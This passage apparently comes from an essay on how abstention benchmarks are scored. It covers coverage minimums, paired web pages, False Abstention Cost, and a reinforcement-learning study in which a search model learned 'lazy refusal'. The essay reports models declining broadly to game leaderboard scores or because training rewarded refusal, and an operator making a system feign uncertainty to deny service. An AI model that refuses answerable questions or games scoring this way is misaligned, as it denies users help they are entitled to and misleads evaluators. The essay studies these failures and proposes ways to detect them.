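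A minimum coverage is simple to apply, but the history and chemistry model would pass a 50% minimum while declining every question in half of the subjects. It would fail if each topic had its own minimum. A weak model may have to guess to meet these minimums, so the evaluator should use them to decide which scores to compare, not as training targets.

Like the paired Arctic science questions, twins differ only in whether the answer is available. *Calling the AI bluff* (2026) uses 42 such pairs of web pages to test programs that extract facts. Its publisher, Earn Honest Dollar, runs a marketplace where software agents buy services from one another. The pages in each pair differ by one row. For example, both might show the decoy "Was $493.00", but only one shows the current price.

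Telling 16 models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess cut the rate at which they invented values from 70.7% to 20.2%. But the published table covers only the pages where the field was missing, so a program that left every field empty would have ranked first. It would have invented no values, while the two best models invented 1 in 36 and 1 in 35. Since each of these pages has a twin that contains the value, an easy remedy is to credit a pair only if the program extracts the value from one page and leaves the field empty on the other. A program that always declined or always answered would then score zero.

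With forced answers, over-conservativeness is the figure to check. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* uses a version called False Abstention Cost, the share of answerable questions the model gets right under a reference prompt but declines under the policy being tested, out of all the answerable questions it gets right under the reference prompt. For the history and chemistry model, over-conservativeness is 0% in history and 100% in chemistry, which average out to a moderate-looking 20% (10/50) overall.

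A model that declines all chemistry questions would score about the same on public and private sets, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal broad declining. The close match that Artificial Analysis reports between them for version 1.1 is reassuring only about training on the test.

### Gaming by design and drift under training

A model may decline broadly because its developer wanted a better score, or because training happened to reward declining. The scores can look identical, but the two causes need different remedies.

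The scoring creates an incentive for deliberate gaming, especially for weak models. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-2B answered 8% of the version 1 questions correctly and had a non-hallucination rate of 78%. At the current index weights, those results would earn 0.8 + 3.9 = 4.7 points, while declining every question would earn 5.

Evidence that a developer has acted on this incentive is much weaker. MiniCPM5-1B is the most striking case, but OpenBMB did not advertise the model's low hallucination rate and explained why the rate was misleading. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* lists two sets of trivia questions among the data for reinforcement learning, which was partly meant to improve reliability. That training may have taught the model to abstain without OpenBMB intending to exploit a leaderboard. The evidence of deliberate design would be stronger if a model declined a question in a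 benchmark's usual format but answered it in ordinary wording, with the same instruction about abstaining. An operator could also make a system feign uncertainty to deny service to some users, and researchers have proposed audits to detect this.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct experimental evidence of drift under training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a refusal. Some runs started directly with reinforcement learning, while others had a warm start, in which the model first learned from 5,000 worked examples by a stronger model. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

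| Training | Right | Declined | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no reward for refusing | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Direct, reward of 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Direct, 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
| Warm start, reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Warm start, 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, refusal is the better choice only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The model refused almost everything, even though the same training without that reward produced a model that was right about half the time. Zhang, Fan and colleagues call this "lazy refusal", because refusing is much easier to learn than a multi-step search. Early in training, the model probably answered correctly so rarely that refusing earned more on average. Once almost every sampled response is a refusal, the rewards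 are nearly equal and GRPO has little to learn from.

Broad declining is harder to spot in the run with 30% unanswerable questions. Accuracy was 30.5%, down from 47.2% in a matching run without them, but the share of answers that were right rose from 47.4% to 58.8%, which looks like progress on its own. Tracking coverage during training would reveal the increase in refusals. The same mix of questions had almost no effect on refusals after a warm start, so a developer can't predict the increase from the training data alone.

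The researchers' solution is to set the reward for refusing separately for each question. If an earlier version of the model had a probability p of being right, the base reward is:

1 − p^γ

Here γ is a setting between 0 and 1, and lower values encourage the model to answer. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.45 if p is 5% and 0.21 if p is 30%. The reward also falls when the model refuses more often across a batch than the estimates imply. After a warm start, this version refused 19.2% of the questions and was right on 66.2% of those it answered. Its overall accuracy was 52.9%, about two points lower than a version trained the same way that almost never refused.

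This method could still teach a model to decline by topic, since it rewards refusals most where the model has been weakest. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that people who ask about minority cultures or use less common languages might consistently hear there is "not enough information". As with a single confidence threshold, one group could be served poorly even when the average is good, so the developer should also compare coverage across languages and user groups.
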